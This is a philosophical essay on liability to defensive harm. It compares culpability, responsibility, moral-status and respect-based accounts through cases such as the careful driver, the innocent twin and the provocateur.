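Failing to help someone raises a similar question. Jimmy is drowning, and Sally could easily pull him out but doesn't want to get her shoes wet. He can save himself only by knocking her into the river with a rock, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Some writers think it is permissible for him to do this, even if she originally had no duty to give up a finger for him. Sally is blameworthy, but she has not formed an intention to kill anyone, so Ferzan's conditions do not cover her.

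The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cases like these suggest culpability can be sufficient for liability without any causal contribution. The culpability account makes the separate claim that culpability is necessary. Someone who thinks all five riflemen are liable can still think that some blameless people are liable too.

### Who pays for the defender's errors

A culpable attacker makes his victim judge quickly how much force she needs, and she may get it wrong. In 2005 Ferzan argued that once the attacker is culpable, the victim's own beliefs about what is necessary and proportionate determine whether her force is justified. This view has some appeal because the attacker, who made her decide under threat, bears the consequences of her mistake.

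McMahan objects to Ferzan's view with the case of a woman in a bad mood who is about to pinch a man hard. He wrongly thinks his life is in danger and fails to notice that he could walk away. He means to knock her out, but he misjudges the blow and kills her. She is culpable, and he believes his response is necessary and proportionate, so on Ferzan's view the killing is justified, even if his beliefs are unreasonable. McMahan thinks it is plainly unjustified.

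In her later work Ferzan gives proportionality a firmer role. An aggressor who culpably makes the defender believe that force is necessary cannot complain that a lesser harm would have stopped him, as long as the harm he suffers is proportionate. This limit seems right, since it would be strange if the woman who pinches people took the risk of a crushed skull as well as the risk of an unnecessary slap.

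### Provoking an attack

People can also lose something through a blameworthy choice without becoming liable to force. In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan (2013) examines people who provoke others into attacking them. One of her cases comes from Judge Talmadge of the Washington Supreme Court. A white supremacist walks into the funeral of a black civil rights leader and shouts racial insults, but threatens no one. Enraged mourners rush at him, and he pulls out a concealed gun and kills several of them.

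Most people would deny that the man who provoked the mourners may claim self-defence, but the usual reason does not apply. The jealous attacker may not fight back because his victim is entitled to use force against him. The mourners are not defending themselves, and they are not entitled to attack a man for his words.

Ferzan concludes that provocateurs lose their defensive rights in a different way from aggressors. The supremacist knowingly created an unjustifiable risk that people would attack him, so he cannot complain or defend himself when they do. She does not think he consented to the attack, since someone who provokes a fight as an excuse for violence wants to keep his grievance against the attackers. He also cannot easily undo what he did, because the crowd is still angry after he apologises, whereas an attacker who stops removes the need for defence.

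The provocateur must have been aware of the risk. Ferzan describes a man who sleeps with a married woman without knowing, or having any reason to know, that she is married. He keeps his right to defend himself when her husband finds them. The risk must also be unjustifiable. People who leave home knowing that a bully may be waiting for them keep their right to defend themselves, because they are free to leave home. Provocateurs give up their defence only against the particular risk they knowingly created, so a man who provokes someone expecting at most a punch should presumably keep his right to resist gunfire, although some American statutes deny it.

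In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. According to Ferzan, even if defending himself would be justified, arranging to do so is wrong because it makes him a vigilante, who usurps the role of the state and undermines the rule of law. This is a good reason to condemn his plan, but it is less clear why wronging the state should make him lose a right against the muggers.

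Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the criminal law mostly bars people from using a defence they contrived, while most theorists would allow the defence and punish the contriving. Larry Alexander, for example, thinks that a provocateur may defend himself against the attack he provoked but is culpable for having provoked it. Ferzan accepts judging the two acts separately when someone recklessly starts a fire and then has to burn a strip of land to contain it. She thinks this approach fails for provocateurs because provoking someone changes what the two parties owe each other.

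Critics object that two kinds of forfeiture are unnecessary and undesirable. The aggressor's loss of his right against force already explains why he may not resist it. The provocateur, however, may not resist force even though others may not use it. If the mourners wrong him by attacking, he has a right to life that he may not defend, even to survive. If he has given up his complaint, so that they do not wrong him, we need another explanation of why they act wrongly.

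A better view might be that provocation reduces what a person may do in his own defence. Because the supremacist is to blame for the fight, he might have to run away or take a beating before he may kill anyone. That would explain why he may not simply open fire, without requiring him to let the crowd kill him. Arneson's principle might also help, since one could use it to compare the supremacist's culpability with the mourners' without adding a second kind of forfeiture.

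### Dangerous people who are not to blame

The main objection to the culpability account is that it protects too many people. Besides the woman in the well and the careful driver, it protects a man attacking under a psychotic delusion and a toddler who has picked up a loaded gun. If only liability or a lesser evil can justify killing, then a person whom one of them is about to kill may not kill in self-defense, even if there is no other way to survive.

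In 2005 McMahan counted Ferzan among the minority who accept roughly this conclusion. She then held that killing an innocent person who threatens you could be excused but not justified. She has since said that liability is one of several grounds for permissible defence. If someone reasonably mistakes you for a murderer and shoots at you, Ferzan now thinks you may shoot back, because you have an agent-relative permission to prefer your own life. You still infringe his right, since he has not forfeited it. She adds that if a falling man would crush five people at the bottom of a well, the number of lives saved would justify killing him.

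This reply restores most of the victim's permission to defend herself, which the culpability account took away. It also fits the thought that killing a deluded man differs in kind from killing a murderer, and may leave the defender owing something to him or his family. But it allows the innocent attacker to fight back, as the woman in the well may, and it makes the number of attackers matter again. A victim may kill as many culpable attackers as she needs to, but if five deluded men attack her, she would be infringing five people's rights to save one life, and it is doubtful that she may give her own life that much extra weight. Thomson's worry about the baby in the dungeon also applies again.

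The most serious problem with this view concerns people who want to help. Suppose a police officer sees a deluded man attacking a stranger with a knife and can stop him only by shooting him dead. On this view, she may not shoot. The man has forfeited nothing, so he is not liable to be killed. One person will die either way, so killing him is not the lesser evil. Nor can she appeal to a preference for her own life or that of someone close to her, since she is protecting neither. Ferzan grants that it is debatable which side third parties should take when the aggressor is innocent, but most people would not find this debatable. The officer also cannot know, in the seconds available, whether the man is deluded or malicious, yet her permission to shoot depends on which he is.

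## The view that responsibility for a threat is enough

If only blameworthy attackers lose their protection, the careful driver whose car is veering towards a pedestrian keeps his full protection. A stranger who could save her only by blowing up the car would have to let her die. McMahan and Michael Otsuka avoid this result by dropping the requirement of blame. On their responsibility account, people are liable to defensive force if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. McMahan adds that the action behind the threat must lack objective justification, so the engineer who diverts the trolley is not liable. The driver is liable because nobody who knew all the facts could justify driving to the cinema in a car that was about to kill someone.

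According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Otsuka counts people as responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions, and aware that what they are doing is dangerous. The jealous attacker meets these conditions, and so does the driver, who has lost control of the car but chose to drive it knowing that cars sometimes kill people. The woman falling down the well controls nothing, and the man with a psychotic delusion is not of sound mind, so neither is liable. The account therefore gives no justification for a police officer to shoot a deluded man, even if that is the only way to stop him.

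### Why the harm should fall on the risk-taker

The argument for the account begins with the fact that someone will be harmed, since either the driver or the pedestrian will die. McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* holds that the liable person is then the one it is most just, or least unjust, to harm.

On this view, who should bear the harm depends on how the two of them came to be in this position. The driver knowingly took a small risk with other people's lives, and the pedestrian did nothing comparable. It is therefore fairer for the driver to bear the harm, so he has no right against the force that would shift it onto him.

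McMahan accepts that the pedestrian could also have prevented the accident, by staying at home, and he concedes that the difference in responsibility between her and the driver is fairly slight. It matters so much because a death can't be divided, so all of the harm goes to whoever is more responsible. If the pedestrian could save herself in a way that left each of them with a moderate injury, he thinks she might have to do that instead of killing the driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2011 he held that even slight differences in responsibility could be decisive. On that view, if we could measure responsibility, and one person were 51 per cent responsible for a deadly threat and another 49 per cent, the first would have to bear all of the harm.

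Kaila Draper gave a short version of the fairness argument in 1993, and Otsuka gave his own a year later without knowing of hers. *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013) develops the argument using the distinction between option luck and brute luck from Ronald Dworkin's work on equality. Option luck is how things turn out when someone takes a risk that they should have anticipated and could have declined, such as buying shares. Brute luck is how risks turn out when they aren't gambles of that kind, as when a meteorite hits someone. A person who loses money on shares can't complain that the loss is unfair. Otsuka thinks the driver is in the same position, except that he gambled with his moral protection against being killed.

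Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, connects arguments of this kind with luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are fair when they come from people's choices and unfair when they come from brute luck. The connection shows that Otsuka's argument is incomplete, because he needs a further reason for thinking that the driver staked his life when he gambled. At a roulette table, the rules fix what each player stands to lose, and someone who bets ten dollars can't lose a house. The driver's stake might have been only a duty to compensate anyone he injured.

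### From the careful driver to the wired telephone

McMahan once assumed that anyone who causes harm by acting voluntarily is at least slightly responsible for it. He changed his mind because of a case in which a terrorist has wired a woman's telephone to a bomb. Since she cannot foresee the explosion, he now thinks she is no more liable than the woman in the well.

Foresight is not enough for liability either. McMahan credits Draper with an objection in which you can escape a murderer only by killing his mother, who could have foreseen a tiny chance that any child of hers would grow up to kill. McMahan replies that having a son does not cause the son's crimes in a way that makes her responsible for them. He contrasts her with an official whose bad legal arguments allow a government to adopt torture. The official is also removed from the harm, but his arguments are part of why the torturer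 acts, so a prisoner who could prevent her torture by harming the official would not wrong him. McMahan does not say in general which causal connections make someone responsible for harm that another person does.

McMahan holds that driving is a risky kind of activity and answering a telephone is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this looks like a difference in degree, since somebody could have wired any telephone to a bomb, though that is much less likely than a car going out of control.

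Suppose, to illustrate the objection, that a careful driver has a one in ten million chance of killing someone on a single trip, and that answering a phone call has a one in a hundred billion chance of setting off a bomb. The trip is then ten thousand times as dangerous as the call. But someone who answers ten calls a day will answer ten thousand in less than three years, and so will expose other people to about the same risk as the driver does on one trip. If that trip is enough to make the driver liable to be killed, it is not obvious why three years of answering calls should create no liability at all.

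The idea that slight differences can be decisive makes this problem worse. The woman with the telephone took a risk of one in a hundred billion, and the person tied to the bomb took none. If she is even slightly responsible for the danger, she is more responsible than her victim and should bear all of the harm. So McMahan has to hold that she is not responsible at all, and he needs a threshold below which taking a risk does not make someone responsible.

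There are some good reasons for setting a threshold of risk. Bazargan points out that everything we do carries some minute risk to others, so taking such a risk doesn't show that a person is willing to endanger people for her own ends, as knowingly taking a larger one does. Otsuka observes that someone who sits down at a table moments before a meteorite hits it has also, in a sense, gambled by choosing that table, but we still see a difference between him and someone who has lost everything at roulette. Burri suggests a test that does not require a number. An activity is foreseeably risky if people may do it only when they observe certain duties of care. Drivers have to check their brakes and watch the road, but nobody has to search a telephone for explosives before answering it.

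Burri's test seems the most promising of these, because we usually know what care an activity requires even when we have no idea of the odds. But it gives no precise boundary, and a person's life may depend on which side of the boundary her activity falls on. Another problem is that the size of the risk depends on how we describe the activity. As Bazargan notes, the chance that driving will kill somebody is not negligible, but it may well be negligible for a well-kept car suffering an unforeseeable mechanical failure and killing a child in a front garden. He thinks such a specific description leaves out the many other ways safe driving can hurt people, but he offers no general rule for choosing descriptions. Although these difficulties don't show that the threshold is arbitrary, they make it hard to believe that someone just above it has lost his right to life while someone just below it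 has lost nothing.

Otsuka finds support for the distinction in how people feel afterwards. He cites Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a passenger would not, and may want to make amends. Otsuka thinks similar regret would be out of place in the woman with the telephone. He may be right, although she would probably be haunted by the call. Either way, the driver's wish to make amends fits a duty to compensate the family at least as well as it fits liability to be killed.

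### The pedestrian's own risk

Seth Lazar objects that the driver and the pedestrian do not differ in the way the fairness argument requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, the pedestrian could also foresee that a car might go out of control while she was walking beside a road. Both are therefore responsible for the fact that somebody now has to die, and it might be fairer to toss a coin. Ferzan and Tadros have raised similar doubts.

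McMahan answers that the driver exposed the pedestrian to a risk of serious harm, while she imposed no comparable risk on him. This seems right. By going for a walk she mainly risked her own life, and she endangers the driver only if she is allowed to blow up his car, but whether she is allowed to do that is the question in dispute. Lazar's point, however, concerns responsibility for the situation in which one of them must die, and a person can contribute to that situation by risking either her own life or someone else's.

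In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) replies by changing the example. He imagines a driver passing through a poor village where cars are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the village has a thousand residents and the trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one of them. If the risk is spread evenly, each villager's chance of dying is one in a billion. The risk the driver imposes could then be large enough to count while each villager's was too small, and he would be solely responsible for the accident.

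The village example shows that the two parties can differ, but only by relying on the threshold that already caused trouble in the telephone example. It also leaves open what to say about people who walk beside busy roads. Bazargan accepts that it can matter if the pedestrian knew the street was dangerous and crossed it anyway to buy ice cream. He thinks that if she is nearly as responsible as the driver, a third party may not kill the driver to save her. This concession is reasonable, but it means the same careful driving could make a man a permissible target on one street and not on the next.

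McMahan introduces another case for a different purpose, but it raises a difficulty for the fairness argument. The driver's car goes out of control and threatens another careful driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers have imposed the same risk on others, but McMahan thinks most people would let the second driver defend herself and would not let the first fight back. He infers that nobody is liable without causing a threat. But if both drivers made the same choice, fairness in distributing the harms of their choices cannot explain why only the first is liable. They differ only in luck, and a defender of the account has to explain why luck should decide who dies here when it seemed unfair to let luck decide between driver and pedestrian.

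Otsuka has a better argument that the driver's choice matters. He imagines that the driver has been thrown from the car, leaving inside only a small child who cannot steer it. The pedestrian seems to have a stronger justification for blowing up the car when the driver is in it than when only the child is. If neither the driver nor the child were liable, and she could appeal only to a prerogative to prefer her own life, her justification should be equally strong in both cases. Otsuka thinks that she may not kill the child at all. Many people will doubt that, but it is hard to deny that the driver has a weaker complaint than the child. This shows that choosing to drive weakens the driver's protection, but not that it removes it.

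### Whether careful driving can cost someone his right to life

Lazar also argues that the account relies on too thin a notion of responsibility. The right not to be killed is about as weighty as a right can be, and it is hard to accept that a person loses it by doing something slightly risky and having extraordinarily bad luck. McMahan anticipates a version of this objection. Going out in public is risky, since a person with no symptoms may be carrying a flu virus that could kill a baby or a very old person, and people ought to know about this danger, unlike the one in the wired telephone case. It would seem absurd if people lost their protection against lethal force by living ordinary lives.

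McMahan replies that nothing exempts the driver from liability. The driver lacks the objective justification that exempts the bomber pilot, and unlike the woman in the well, he is responsible for what he does. Since he will violate the pedestrian's right unless she stops him, McMahan does not see how he could be free of liability. But if everyone starts with a right to life, we need a reason to think the driver has lost it, and the lack of a special exemption is not such a reason. McMahan admits that most people have only weak intuitions about the driver, and says this is why we need a theory to guide us. But if our intuitions about the driver are weak, what a theory implies about him also gives us little reason to trust it.

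David Rodin shares Ferzan's worry that liability would be unfair to a driver who takes all reasonable care. In reply, Bazargan appeals to what the law calls private necessity. A man who is bleeding heavily after an accident that was nobody's fault breaks into an empty cabin to bandage himself and call for help. Like Thomson with the steak, he acts rightly but has to pay the owner, in his case for the window he broke and the bandages he used. So a person can become liable to a cost by acting permissibly. Making him pay may be unfair, but it is less unfair than making the owner pay.

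The owner can claim compensation from the injured man for the window but could not have stopped him by force, so perhaps the driver should also owe only compensation. Bazargan answers that force would have prevented the injured man from doing something permissible given all the facts. The driver's act is permissible only relative to his evidence, and nobody who knew the facts would have a reason to let him carry on and hit the pedestrian.

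Bazargan also doesn't think that bodily harm is special in requiring blame. Suppose a man carelessly injures both himself and someone else, and each of them needs expensive operations. A court might make him pay for the other person's operations even if he then couldn't afford his own. Bazargan calls this man nonculpable but also says he acts negligently, and elsewhere counts negligent wrongdoers as culpable. The example would be more convincing if the injuries came from a blameless accident. For instance, someone who takes every precaution when setting off legal fireworks might still owe compensation if a stray rocket puts out a passer-by's eye.

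Bazargan acknowledges that these arguments do not prove that the driver is liable, but only remove one reason for denying it. In English and American law, a careful driver does not even owe damages to the person he injures. Bazargan attributes this to the belief that driving benefits everyone, including pedestrians. McMahan thinks the law would be more just if the driver had to pay, but that lawmakers must also consider the rule's wider effects.

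Otsuka's comparison with gambling is least convincing when someone has a duty to take the risk. An ambulance driver on the way to an accident may know that her trip is as dangerous as any other, but she isn't free to stay at home. In 2005 McMahan still thought she would be liable if her ambulance went out of control, partly because he saw no place to draw a line between her trip and a trip to the cinema. Trips in between include taking a child to the doctor, taking a sick dog to the vet and going to give a philosophy talk. In a later passage from *Killing in War*, which Otsuka quotes, McMahan counts the ordinary driver's lack of a moral reason to drive as part of the case against her. That leaves more room to excuse the ambulance driver, but it still requires a line between drivers who are liable and drivers who aren't.

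Bazargan thinks a hypothetical agreement protects the ambulance driver. We are all better off with ambulances, so we would all accept the small risk they bring. He denies that this agreement covers ordinary driving, because public transport could do the same job more safely. This makes whether someone may be killed depend on a contentious claim about transport policy, and the claim is plainly false in many places where people have no buses or trains.

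Jonathan Quong holds that the benefits of driving justify the practice of careful driving, so people have no right that others refrain from it, and the driver therefore threatens no right of the pedestrian's. Frowe disputes this view in *Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (2021). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her and Kerah Gordon-Solmon among those who think fairness requires people to bear the harm that results from their own risky activities. On that view, a society can have good reason to let people drive without deciding that the people they hit should bear the harm. It seems possible to have no right that your neighbour stay off the road and still have a right that he not run you over. If so, Quong's argument does not free the driver from liability, but we still need to know how much liability a small risk can create.

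### Partial liability and the lesser evil

Bazargan agrees that the driver is liable to something but denies that he is liable to be killed. On what Bazargan calls the complex account, people are liable to no more than a share of the harm they threaten, in proportion to their responsibility for it. Someone who is 5 per cent responsible for a deadly threat is liable to as much force as someone fully responsible for a harm 5 per cent as bad as death. Bazargan suggests a broken wrist as an example. Nobody may kill a person to stop him from breaking someone else's wrist, so the driver's liability alone does not justify killing him.

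To justify killing him, Bazargan adds a lesser-evil justification. Part of the harm is covered by the driver's liability, and the rest infringes his right but prevents something worse. It is not obvious that this can work, since one person will die whatever happens. Bazargan illustrates the difficulty with numbers that he stipulates and does not claim to have measured:

- The driver is 5 per cent responsible for the threat.
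- Full culpability for a harm makes a person liable to ten times that harm.
- Each person would lose 60 years of life by dying.
- A lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be ten times the harm inflicted.

Five per cent of 60 years is 3 years, and ten times that is 30. The driver is therefore liable to a harm equal to losing 30 years of life, half of what he would lose by dying. Imposing the other 30 years of loss requires a lesser-evil justification. At the required ratio of ten to one, killing him would have to prevent a loss of 300 years. The justification fails because that is five times the 60 years the pedestrian has to lose.

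Bazargan closes this gap by discounting the part of the driver's harm that goes beyond his liability. When we compare the two deaths, that part should count for less than the same harm to the pedestrian, because the driver bears some responsibility for their predicament and she bears none. Bazargan does not say how large the discount should be, but we can work out the minimum from his numbers. Since ten times 6 is 60, the extra 30 years must count for no more than 6, a fifth of their usual weight.

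Bazargan uses the driver's responsibility twice, once to make him liable to half the harm and again to discount the other half. He argues that this is not double counting, because two different kinds of unfairness are involved. Whoever dies will suffer more than they are liable to. But only the pedestrian, if she dies, will also have the complaint that somebody more responsible than she is has escaped unharmed.

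One advantage of the combined view is that it limits how many careful drivers a pedestrian may kill. Suppose that several cars go out of control independently, and each will kill her unless she destroys it. Almost everyone thinks there is a limit to how many drivers she may kill to save herself. If every driver is fully liable, it is hard to see where that limit could come from. On the combined view, the infringements add up. If we count each driver's extra 30 years as 3, the ratio of ten to one allows her to kill two drivers, for a total of 6, but not a third.

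McMahan has tried to explain the limit without giving up full liability. Bazargan reports him as saying that killing a careful driver leaves a "residual injustice", because the driver suffers more than his fair share of a harm that nobody could divide. He adds that enough of these injustices can outweigh the pedestrian's claim. Bazargan objects that if the driver has no right against being killed, he can complain about his luck but not about how anyone has treated him. McMahan could say that a death may count against an act even when the act wrongs nobody. In *The Limits of Self-Defense* he suggests that harming liable people may always be bad in itself. But this would apply to murderers too, and most people think a victim may kill as many murderers as she has to.

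The combined view also explains why somebody might owe compensation to the driver's family, since killing him infringes a right he still has. A less welcome result is that he may be allowed to fight back. Bazargan accepts that people may generally resist even a justified infringement of their right to life, so the driver could kill the pedestrian to stop her from destroying his car. McMahan thinks this would be unjust, because the driver chose to expose her to the risk.

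On Bazargan's view, a person's liability grows with both the harm she threatens and her responsibility for it. He describes a careful driver whose load of explosives is about to kill twenty people. If she is 5 per cent responsible, her share is equal to one death, and she is liable to be killed after all. This seems more plausible than saying that anyone responsible for a threat to a single life is liable to be killed. But when only one life is at stake, the combined view still depends on the idea that it is fairer to kill the person who took the risk. Anyone who agrees with Lazar that careful driving is too slight a reason to take away a man's right to life may also think it too slight a reason to count thirty years of his life as six.

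## Mistaken defenders and the view that liability comes from disregarding rights

Unlike the careful driver, some equally blameless people intend to injure or kill, because they have good reason to think that someone is attacking them. The best-known example is McMahan's innocent twin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a homeowner has seen on the news that the twin's murderous brother has escaped from the local prison. When the twin rings her doorbell to ask for a telephone, she mistakes him for his brother and aims her shotgun at him.

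Nobody could reasonably blame her, since she has good evidence that the man at the door is about to kill her. But the twin has done nothing to lose his rights, and according to McMahan, most people think he is permitted to kill her if that is his only way to survive.

On the culpability account, the homeowner's mistake does not make her liable. The twin may still shoot back if he has a prerogative to prefer his own life, as Ferzan now holds, but a neighbour who knows both brothers may not shoot the homeowner to save him. On the responsibility account, she is liable for the same reason as the driver, so the neighbour may shoot her. She chose to aim a gun at someone, knowing that people who do this are sometimes wrong about who they are facing.

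This explanation makes the size of the risk important, and the homeowner's risk may be very small. Few murderers have an identical twin, and hardly any of those twins will break down near the right prison on the right day. Her chance of being wrong might be one in ten million, the same as a careful driver's chance of killing someone on a single trip. The two would then have taken the same risk with an innocent person's life, so it should be equally easy to accept that each is liable. Yet philosophers have found the driver's liability much harder to accept. Jonathan Quong thinks they are right to treat the two cases differently, and that the difference has nothing to do with the odds.

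### What the homeowner takes for granted

Quong calls his theory the moral status account. It says that a person becomes liable by treating someone else as if he lacked a right that he in fact has. More exactly, a person is liable for an act if three things are true:

- Whether the act is permissible on her evidence depends on the assumption that somebody lacks a right that people normally have.
- That person does have the right.
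- He therefore faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to his rights.

If the homeowner's beliefs were the same except that she knew the man at the door still had his right not to be shot, she would have to put the gun down. Her evidence permits her to shoot only because it suggests that he has lost this right by coming to kill her. Since he has not lost it, she is liable.

If we tell the driver that everyone in town has a full right to life, she may still drive to the cinema. Quong holds that people have no right against careful driving. His reasons are that driving has benefits, that its risks do not fall mainly on some groups of people, and that the harm is incidental to it. The judgment that people may drive already takes the pedestrian's interests into account, and the driver does not need to assume that the pedestrian has fewer rights than anyone else.

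The account handles the woman with the wired telephone just as easily. However many calls she answers, she does not assume that anyone lacks a right, so Quong does not need to say how much risk makes someone responsible. This is an important advantage over McMahan's theory, which needs a threshold somewhere between driving and answering a telephone.

Someone can treat another person as if he lacked a right without being hostile or even having a false belief about rights in general. The homeowner might be a pacifist by temperament who would be horrified to learn the truth. The jealous attacker may know that his victim has a right to life. His attack is not permissible on his evidence, but it could be permissible only if the victim had lost that right, and this seems to be enough for the account to apply to him.

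Quong's account also covers attackers who turn out to be harmless, because it includes apparent threats. In one of McMahan's cases, a villain points a gun at you and begins to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is not. The villain poses no threat to your life, so he cannot be liable under a theory that requires an actual threat. McMahan considers extending liability to culpable attempts, though he allows that killing the villain might still be unjustified because it would be pointless. Quong's account already makes the villain liable, because he has treated you as if you had no right to live.

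The requirement that the other person really has the right causes a puzzle when two people make the same mistake about each other. Suppose two strangers meet in a dark lane. Each has excellent evidence that the other is the escaped murderer, and they raise their guns at the same moment. If both still have a right to life, each is treating the other as if he lacked a right that he has, so both are liable. But if both are liable, neither has the right, so neither is mistaken about the other's rights and neither is liable after all. The best solution is probably to ask what rights they had just before they raised their guns. Each had a right to life then, so each becomes liable, and neither would wrong the other by firing. That result is strange, though the case is also unusual. McMahan's account faces the same puzzle, because an unjust threat is by definition a threat to someone who still has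 a right against it.

### Respect and fairness

McMahan and Otsuka base the homeowner's liability on fairness. Quong agrees with them that only people who are responsible for what they do can be liable, so the man with a psychotic delusion and the woman falling down the well keep their rights. But he thinks liability comes simply from failing to respect someone's rights, not from how harm can be shared fairly.

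Quong therefore does not need to compare the homeowner's responsibility with the twin's. Suppose the twin had heard about the escape and knew that people in the area were frightened, but rang the bell anyway because he was cold. He could then foresee that someone might mistake him for his brother. If the homeowner's evidence is good enough, he might be as responsible as she is for the fact that one of them now has to die. On a view that compares responsibility, fairness might then require them to toss a coin. For Quong this makes no difference, because aiming a shotgun at the caller treats him as if he lacked rights, and ringing a doorbell does not treat anyone that way. Quong's answer seems better, because a man should not have to stay out in the cold to keep his right to life.

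Quong's different treatment of the homeowner and the driver is more doubtful. Everyone benefits from living in a society where people may defend themselves on good evidence, though everyone also runs a small risk of being mistaken for a murderer. If the benefits of careful driving mean that pedestrians have no right against it, the benefits of careful self-defence seem to mean that the twin has no right against that either. The homeowner would then be making no mistake about the twin's rights, and she would not be liable.

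Quong can answer that the driver harms the pedestrian only as a side effect, whereas the homeowner aims at the person she will kill. That difference is real, and many philosophers think intentional harm is harder to justify. But the question is whether the victim has a right not to be killed, and both the pedestrian and the twin are killed. If a useful practice cannot take away the twin's right, we need a further reason to think it can limit the pedestrian's.

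The contrast also exposes Quong's account to much the same objection as the culpability account. If the driver is not liable, a stranger normally may not blow up her car to save the pedestrian.

Defenders of the culpability account also object that Quong makes the homeowner liable on the same basis as a murderer. Suppose an enemy who knows the twin's identity has also come to the house to kill him. Both the enemy and the homeowner are about to fire, and the neighbour can stop them both by shooting either one. Almost everyone would say that he should shoot the enemy. But both attackers treat the twin as if he had no right to life, so Quong's account of liability gives no reason to choose between them, and he has to find one elsewhere. This suggests that culpability matters in some way, even if it doesn't decide who has lost a right, but it doesn't show that the homeowner is not liable.

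### A homeowner with a child to protect

Some critics find it especially hard to accept that the homeowner is liable when her evidence suggests she has a duty to shoot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lars Christie and Victor Tadros with this kind of objection, and illustrates it by making the twin's brother a notorious child-killer. The homeowner then has excellent evidence that the man at the door will murder her child unless she uses force. Parents plausibly have a duty to defend their children against murderers. If she put the gun down and the man turned out to be the killer, people would say she had failed her child.

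This is a serious problem for the argument from fairness. Someone who loses money at roulette cannot complain, because she chose to play. The homeowner could have avoided the risk only by doing what she had reason to believe was wrong, so it seems unfair that she should lose her life because the man turned out not to be the murderer. The ambulance driver raises a similar difficulty for the responsibility account, but she took her job voluntarily, while the homeowner had no say in the murderer's escape.

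Quong denies that the homeowner keeps her right in this version, and he can do so without calling her a gambler. On his account, she is liable because she treats the twin as if he had lost his right to life, whether her evidence makes shooting optional or required. The duty depends on the same false assumption as the permission. If she knew that the twin still had his right, she would have neither a duty nor permission to shoot him.

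This answer explains why the child makes no difference to the twin. It would be odd if he had a weaker claim to protection at houses where children live. But it explains less well why the homeowner should lose her own right. The fact that the twin still has his right to life implies only that shooting him would wrong him. Someone could accept this and still think that the homeowner, who has done everything anyone could ask of her, has a right to life too.

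If neither the homeowner nor the twin has lost any rights, the neighbour cannot justify killing either of them on grounds of liability. Nor would killing the homeowner be the lesser evil, since it would save only one life. The neighbour would therefore have to stand by while she shot a man who had come to borrow a telephone. It is more plausible that he may step in, whether or not there is a child upstairs. He would have good reason to feel terrible afterwards, and perhaps a duty to help the child. But if he may kill the homeowner to save one person, it is hard to see how she could still have a full right that he not kill her.

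This argument is not conclusive, because the same test may support more liability than Quong wants. Some people will think that the neighbour may also destroy the careful driver's car to save the pedestrian, or even shoot the man with the psychotic delusion. Quong can use the test in the homeowner's case only if he can explain why it gives the wrong result in the other two cases.

### Respecting a right by taking care

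Burri agrees that liability has to do with respect for rights, but she takes respect to depend on what a person does with the evidence she has. In an earlier paper, she questioned whether liability is a matter of distributing harm at all. She proposes that when you use force against a serial killer who is trying to strangle you, this is best understood as enforcing your right against interference. She does not think this refutes the responsibility account, since someone could hold that we may enforce our rights against anyone responsible for a threat to them. But she thinks it makes theories on which people become liable by doing what is impermissible from their own point of view particularly promising.

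Burri (2025), in *Respect for Rights and Liability to Defensive Harm*, develops a theory of rights to go with this. She argues that a central purpose of our rights is to guide other people on the steps they must take to avoid harming us. This guidance must cover how to deliberate and act given the limits of what they know, so the duties that come with a right depend entirely on the agent's epistemic position. An agent respects the right by carrying out those duties and disrespects it by failing to.

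Burri calls the account a hybrid because a right still protects us against an objective harm. Suppose a nurse checks the label on a bottle against the patient's chart and gives the right dose, but the factory has put poison in the bottle and the patient dies. His right protects him against poisoning rather than careless reading of labels. But the nurse can act only on what she is able to find out, so his right requires her to take care, and she did. On Burri's account, she respected his right even though he suffered the harm it is meant to prevent. Burri argues that this is less paradoxical than it sounds.

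On this account, a person becomes liable by disrespecting someone's rights. The homeowner therefore seems not to be liable if she looked as carefully as the situation allowed before taking aim. If she raised the gun without looking at the twin's face, or ignored a neighbour shouting that he was harmless, she would have broken a duty she owed him. So the account seems to cover more cases than Ferzan's, which requires awareness of wrongdoing and leaves out negligence. Burri and Quong both base liability on a failure to respect rights, but they seem to disagree about the standard case. Quong asks whether the homeowner is right about what rights the twin has, while Burri asks whether she has taken the care that those rights require.

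Burri also makes the extent of liability depend on evidence. Someone who disrespects another person's rights is liable to whatever harm the defender reasonably perceives as necessary and proportionate in light of that conduct. The villain with the empty gun is therefore liable to be killed, since you have every reason to think that only killing him will save you. Unlike Ferzan's earlier view, Burri's would not make a woman liable to be killed for pinching a man, because no reasonable person would think that a pinch threatens his life.

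The view that people cannot lose their right to life if they do everything others could ask of them has some appeal. It also gives people rules they can follow at the moment they have to act. But it has difficulty with the case of the twin, who has a right not to be killed and is about to be killed by a woman who is respecting that right. If he may shoot her, the justification must be something other than her liability, such as a prerogative to prefer his own life, and that prerogative would not normally extend to the neighbour. So anyone who is confident that the neighbour may help the twin has a reason to prefer Quong's use of the idea of respect to Burri's.

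### Wrongs that do not depend on a mistake about rights

Quong and Burri both assume that nobody becomes liable without acting against someone's rights or at least disrespecting them. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) argues that acting impermissibly, all things considered, is enough. Some actions seem seriously wrong even though they wrong nobody. For example, a reckless policy might change who meets whom, so that the people who later suffer from it would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy wrongs them, but we might be permitted to use force to stop it. Bowen and Goodrich also think that a person who threatens someone who has consented to the harm can be liable, and that people may become liable by harming animals even if animals have no rights.

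The most persuasive case involves animals. If a man is beating a dog, you may surely push him away without wronging him. Quong could reply that this only shows that dogs have rights. Many people would agree, but it would be surprising if we had to settle whether dogs have rights before we could know whether the push wrongs the man.

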